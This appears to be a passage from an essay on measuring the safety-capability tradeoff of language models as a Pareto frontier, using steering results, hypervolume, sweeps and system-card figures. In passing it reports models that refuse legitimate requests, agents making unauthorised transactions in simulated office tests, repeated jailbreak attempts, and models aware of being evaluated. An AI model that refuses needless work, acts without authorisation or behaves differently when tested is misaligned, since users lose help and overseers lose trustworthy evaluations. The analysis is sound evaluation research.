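| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Wolf and colleagues conclude that a little steering is worthwhile because alignment improves faster than helpfulness declines. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it gives only an upper limit on helpfulness, which can't show that helpfulness stays high. They found k to be at most 0.5. With k = 0.5, the limit stays above the starting helpfulness of 0.8 until the steering strength r reaches about 2.8, so below that strength the theorem doesn't imply that helpfulness falls.

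The experiments are better evidence. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 (13B) towards harmless and non-racist responses, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the alignment score in every case. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming problems peaked near zero strength and fell roughly parabolically on either side. At 2.5, the drop in knowledge scores was still moderate.

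The sizes of these effects were harder to predict than their shape. Fitting the curves to the alignment results gave *a* between 0.5 and 3 and *b* between 0.33 and 0.66, but estimating them directly from the model's representations gave 0.1 to 0.4 for both. Since the bound contains *b*², estimating *b* at half its true value makes this term four times too small. A developer who relied on the direct estimates could underestimate both the benefit and the harm of steering.

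Wolf and colleagues' assumption that steering has random effects on unrelated abilities corresponds to an angle near 90° in Young's theory. Young predicts that maximum safety causes no loss of capability at that angle, because he counts only first-order effects. Wolf and colleagues found a second-order loss, so a tax rate of zero wouldn't mean that safety leaves capability unchanged. They caution that their results may not carry over to fine-tuning, which combines many small changes to several behaviours and need not disturb other abilities at random. They expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better.

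### A location and a slope

A Pareto-stationarity guarantee doesn't determine the final model's safety or capability. If Young's formula held, a developer who knew the angle and the budget B could calculate both relative to the starting model. At 120°, for example, the possible outcomes would range from a safety gain of 0.87B with no loss of capability to a safety gain of B with a capability loss of 0.5B.

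The formula also gives the slope of the frontier, the rate at which a developer can exchange capability for safety. At 120°, giving up the first 0.1B of capability adds 0.046B to the safety gain, but increasing the loss from 0.4B to 0.5B adds only 0.006B, so most developers would probably stop well before maximum safety.

A stationary point also has a slope, but a developer can calculate it only after training. If the gradients cancel with a weight of 0.2 on safety and 0.8 on capability, the safety gradient is four times as long as the capability gradient. A small step along the frontier then lowers the safety loss by four units for each unit it adds to the capability loss.

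The two kinds of result describe different situations. In Young's linear theory, the gradients never change, so unless they already cancel at the start, no point is Pareto stationary and training stops only when the budget runs out. A real model's gradients change during training, and Young acknowledges that the safety and capability directions may rotate. OGPSA, for example, protected some abilities much less well when its directions were never updated. An angle measured before training could therefore be out of date long before the model reaches a stationary point.

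## How should the alignment tax be measured as a frontier?

No theory yet predicts the frontier reliably, so a developer has to estimate it from trained models. The alignment tax then becomes a function of how much safety the developer requires. For a stated base model, dataset and computing budget, let C(s) be the highest capability score of any attainable model with a safety score of at least s. Let C* be the highest capability score with no safety requirement. The tax at safety level s is

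T(s) = C* − C(s)

Raising s can only rule models out, so T(s) never falls as s rises. A trained model with safety s and capability c is below C* by

C* − c = T(s) + (C(s) − c)

The first term is the capability given up by moving along the frontier, and the second is the capability lost by falling short of it. If the five models in the first section's table were the only attainable ones, C* would be 80 and C(80) would be 72. Model D, with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 65, is 15 points below C*. A safety score of 80 requires giving up eight of those points, and the other seven are shortfall from the frontier.

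We can only estimate C(s) by taking the best capability score among the models that are safe enough, and a run that nobody tried might have done better. Apart from measurement noise, the runs therefore give an inner estimate, a curve that lies on or inside the frontier. Underestimating C(s) makes the tax look too high, but the runs also underestimate C*, which makes the tax look too low. A developer who tunes the safety training carefully and the capability-only baseline carelessly could report a tax of zero without having come near the frontier.

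### Two methods, four safety levels

Suppose two papers start from the same base model, with a capability score of 80, and use the same data and compute. Suppose also that 80 is the best attainable score without a safety requirement. One paper publishes a single model trained with method A, which scores 90 on safety and 74 on capability. The other publishes a model trained with method B, which scores 85 and 77. The capability losses are 6 and 3 points, so B looks cheaper. Someone then runs both methods at several settings:

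| Safety | Capability with A | Capability with B | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 79 | 78.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 85 | 78 | 77 | 2 | 3 |
| 90 | 74 | 72 | 6 | 8 |
| 95 | 66 | 60 | 14 | 20 |

A is better at every safety level. B appeared to lose less capability only because its paper reported a less safe model. If we take A's curve as the best available estimate of the frontier, 2 of the 3 points in B's published loss come from reaching a safety score of 85, and the other point is shortfall. All 6 of A's points count as movement along the curve until a third method does better, which would mean that some of them were shortfall too.

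A developer can also see from the curve how much capability is lost with each further gain in safety. With A, raising safety from 80 to 85 lowers capability by one point, and raising it from 90 to 95 lowers capability by eight. The weight sweeps of Xin and colleagues and the reward curves of Lin and colleagues make these losses visible, but a pair of before-and-after scores does not.

### Hypervolume

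Real curves often cross, and then neither method is better everywhere. Researchers often summarise each curve by its hypervolume, a measure that *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) traces to Zitzler and Thiele. With two scores, each model defines a rectangle with its operating point at one corner and a fixed reference point at the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. Chen and colleagues call it one of the most widely used measures of a set of solutions, because it rewards both closeness to the frontier and variety.

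Take a reference point with a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 50. Between safety scores of 60 and 80, A's tallest rectangle reaches a capability of 79, which gives an area of 20 × 29 = 580. The remaining strips are each 5 wide and add 140, 120 and 80, for a total of 920. B's total is 865. Other reference points give different margins:

| Reference point (safety, capability) | A | B | A's lead |
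|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 50) | 2,660 | 2,575 | 3% |
| (60, 50) | 920 | 865 | 6% |
| (78.5, 58.1) | 250 | 204 | 22% |

With the first reference point, 87% of A's area lies below a safety score of 80, where neither method has any models. The choice of reference point can also reverse a ranking. If we use only the two published models, A has the larger area measured from (60, 50) (720 versus 675), but B does measured from (0, 50) (2,295 versus 2,160).

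Researchers have no common rule for choosing the reference point. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) puts it at zero accuracy for most of its datasets. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on language-model alignment, takes the worst score that any compared method gets on each objective and subtracts a tenth of the range. The last row of the table uses this rule. Adding one very poor method to the comparison changes every other method's hypervolume under this rule, so readers can't compare the figures across papers.

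A reference point close to the best solutions causes the opposite problem. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that weaker algorithms can then fall outside the measured region, leaving only the best one with a score above zero. For safety and capability, it would make more sense to use the lowest scores the developer would accept, and to fix them before seeing results.

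Hypervolume is also a poor measure of how evenly the models are spread. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), which adjusts a model's responses during generation, compares several methods at seven weight settings each. Five of Rewarded Soups' settings were on the measured front, compared with four of Swiss-Knife's, but the five were bunched together, so a developer who wanted a point in one of the gaps would have had no model to choose.

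### A protocol for comparing methods

A fair comparison begins with a sweep of every method. For a weighted sum, that means varying the weights. The alternative is to vary a constraint, which Peitz and Hotegni call the ε-constraint method:

minimise the capability loss, subject to safety loss ≤ ε

Each value of ε targets one point on the curve C(s). The method can reach the inward-curving stretches that a weighted sum misses, but the optimisation problem is harder. MGDA has no weights or limits to vary, but its result depends on the units of the losses and on the starting model, so a researcher can vary those instead.

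Evenly spaced settings don't guarantee models evenly spaced along the frontier. Peitz and Hotegni warn that it may be very hard or even impossible to cover the frontier well by changing the weights or starting MGDA from many points. In *Swiss-Knife*, the rank correlation between the weight requested for an objective and the score achieved on it was only 0.21, and about zero without the method's normalisation step. Researchers should therefore plot the scores the models achieve, look for gaps, and add settings there.

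Each method should get the same tuning budget, in computing time as well as number of runs, because gradient surgery slows each step. The comparison should always include a tuned weighted sum, as the multi-task experiments showed.

The researchers should also repeat each setting with several random seeds and report the uncertainty. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, then tested it on mathematics, running each experiment five times. The score on AMC23, a small set of competition problems, rose from 33.1 to 40.5, but the standard errors were 6.8 and 4.3, so a gain of this size could easily be chance. On the larger MATH-500, the standard errors were below one point. A safety paper with one run and a small benchmark might have presented the same seven-point gain as a negative alignment tax.

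Small differences between curves take a lot of data to establish. At a safety level of 90, A's capability is 74 and B's is 72. If these are percentages of questions answered correctly, each model would need to answer nearly 4,000 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this number, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, which can only be measured by training with more seeds.

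Picking the best of many runs biases the reported score upward. If nine models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the models on one set of questions and reporting their scores on another. Safety scores are uncertain too. A model that scores 90, give or take 2, may not meet a requirement of 90, so it is safer to compare the lower end of the interval with the requirement.

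The main result should be a table of the best capability at several fixed safety levels, with uncertainty intervals. A straight line between two runs would be misleading, because its points describe random mixtures of the two models, which are safe only on average. Hypervolume can follow the table, with its reference point stated.

### Choosing the axes

The frontier needs a separate axis for needless refusal, or at least a fixed limit on it. The most obvious safety measure is the share of harmful requests that a model helps with, and a model can score perfectly on that by refusing everything. SAVeR²'s small tax, for example, comes from averages that leave out needless refusal.

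In *Swiss-Knife*'s comparison, the safest method, MOD, scored 0.992 on safety but only 0.348 on response quality, while Swiss-Knife scored 0.800 on quality. A plot of safety against an unrelated ability might not have shown this gap.

Resistance to attack is different from behaviour on ordinary requests. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model, uses a stricter measure for this reason. In one test, the attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and for a budget of n attacks the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Plotting this score against n shows how quickly protection declines with repeated attacks. Capability at a safety level of 90 could differ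 greatly between n = 1 and n = 100.

Averages over kinds of failure can also hide large differences between them. OpenAI tested agents on simulated office work, without the policy that tells them when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, had an overall misaligned outcome rate of 18.8%, but its rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 6.8%. A developer who cares most about payments should plot the rate of unauthorised transactions separately.

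Rare and severe failures are the hardest to plot, because a test may not contain any. After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still fail 1% of the time, which is far too often if a failure means helping someone build a biological weapon. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked a planted target, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't show the model would respect every boundary. It adds that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what can be learned from such tests. For these failures, a separate pass-or-fail requirement is probably better than a point on a curve.

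Capability also needs several axes, or several curves, because safety training can harm coding without harming mathematics. Even the measurement of a single ability depends on scoring choices. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 before OpenAI adjusted for answer length and 51.8 afterwards. Safety training that changed the length of answers could therefore produce or hide a measured tax through length alone.

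Training losses are a poor substitute for any of these measures. InstructGPT's loss on held-out examples got worse while people's ratings of its responses improved. A developer choosing a model therefore needs a frontier based on how models behave, though one based on losses would be the right one for checking a convergence theorem.

### What recent system cards publish

Developers have begun to use the language of Pareto improvement in their system cards, but they mostly report single points. OpenAI's card for Astra includes a "Safety Pareto chart" that compares how safely models handle harmful requests with how helpful they are on legitimate ones. Astra dominates GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on these two measures, so OpenAI is right to call the result a Pareto improvement in a separate safety overview. But the chart doesn't show that Astra is on its own frontier, because the three models differ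 in much more than their safety training. The helpfulness axis also measures willingness to help, not the ability to solve hard problems.

Single points are harder to interpret when neither model's point dominates the other's. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more requests that it should accept. With only one point per model, we can't tell whether Sonnet 5 is further along the same frontier, on a better one, or further below its own.

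Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card gives even less of the information needed to plot a frontier, because it lists safety results as changes from the previous model. A change of +1.17 percentage points in text safety, where lower is better, can't be plotted without the earlier score. The phrase "low unjustified refusals" doesn't give a value for the other axis.

The closest thing to a public sweep comes from safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributes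 the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. Because the underlying model is the same, this is an unusually clean measurement of how much one safeguard lowers performance.

The comparison is also noisy. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors were independent, the 5.1-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.8. paddo calls the gap real, and Anthropic's explanation makes that plausible, but based on the scores alone, the gap falls just short of the usual threshold of two standard errors.

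The size of the gap depends on how evaluators score a blocked task. On Terminal-Bench, an older model, Opus 4.8, took over when the safeguards intervened. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave such tasks a score of zero. If a model solves 80% of tasks, its replacement solves 60%, and safeguards block a random 10% of tasks, the combined system scores 78% when the replacement's answers count and 72% when they don't, a loss of 2 or 8 points. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers evaluated the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis counted the replacement's answers, while Vals AI published both scores. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, so the scoring method could matter a great deal there.

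The choice of safety axis also matters. According to a passage paddo quotes from the card, Fable with its replacement models measures slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, because those older models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. If we plotted only Terminal-Bench and that alignment measure, Mythos would dominate Fable, and the safeguards would seem to have no benefit. But the safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model in biology and cybersecurity, which neither axis measures.

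A deployed system's operating point can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Readers can't judge these choices without knowing how much misuse each setting stops and how much legitimate work it blocks. The newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with two levels of safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so the same comparison is possible for them.

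### Can anyone afford a sweep?

The most practical objection is that nobody will train a frontier model nine times to draw a curve. If safety training were a short final stage, repeating it might be feasible: if the stage used 2% of the total compute, four extra settings would add 8%. But OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ranged from composition of the pre-training data to grading in reinforcement learning. A sweep of all those choices would mean repeating most of the training.

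A developer can use less compute by sweeping smaller models, as Royer and colleagues did for image classifiers, and using the results to choose a method and a range of loss weights. These results are better for ranking methods than for predicting the size of the tax, which may not carry over to the larger model. Testing copies of the model saved during training, or averaging its parameters from before and after safety training, also takes less compute because it gives several points from one run.

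Some settings can be changed without new training. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) varies the preference weights in steps of 0.2 while the model is in use, and draws a front for a safety task. OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as high-risk. Running the same safety and capability tests at each setting of that boundary would give a short curve for the full-sized model. With a safeguard classifier, the developer can score a set of harmful and harmless requests once, then calculate how many of each any threshold would block.

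These curves are also inner estimates, because they show what a developer can get by adjusting one trained system, and retraining might achieve a better tradeoff. But measuring even two more settings, one on each side of the intended one, would show whether a little more safety lowers capability by half a point or by ten.

The baseline C* may be easier to obtain than it seems. Anthropic mentions a "helpful-only" version of its model, which has no safeguards, and says that outside evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training. Publishing the capability scores of both versions would give an estimate of the tax at one level of safety. The estimate would be rough because the helpful-only version may not have had the same amount of training or tuning as the released model.

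### Requirements before trades

A second objection is moral. If a model must not help anyone build a biological weapon, then asking how many points of coding ability it loses by refusing may seem to treat the refusal as negotiable. Drawing a curve could also tempt a developer under commercial pressure to lower the standard. In the example, dropping the safety requirement from 90 to 85 would cut method A's loss from 6 points to 2.

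The frontier definition doesn't require anyone to make that trade, because C(s) already treats safety as a requirement and counts only models that score at least s. A developer can set minimum safety scores for several kinds of harm, discard every model that misses one, and compare the rest. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) does this on a smaller scale when it selects training examples for AI agents. It first removes candidates that fall below minimum scores for utility, over-refusal and control, then finds the Pareto optimal ones among the rest. The first step removes candidates that merely refuse, which could otherwise be Pareto optimal because of their safety.

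The order matters because a weighted sum or a hypervolume can let a large capability gain make up for unacceptable safety. With a safety requirement of 90, B's published model fails, however capable it is. A's published model passes, and its 6-point loss is then a reason to look for better training methods. If the developer set the requirement before seeing the curve, the loss is not a reason to reconsider it.
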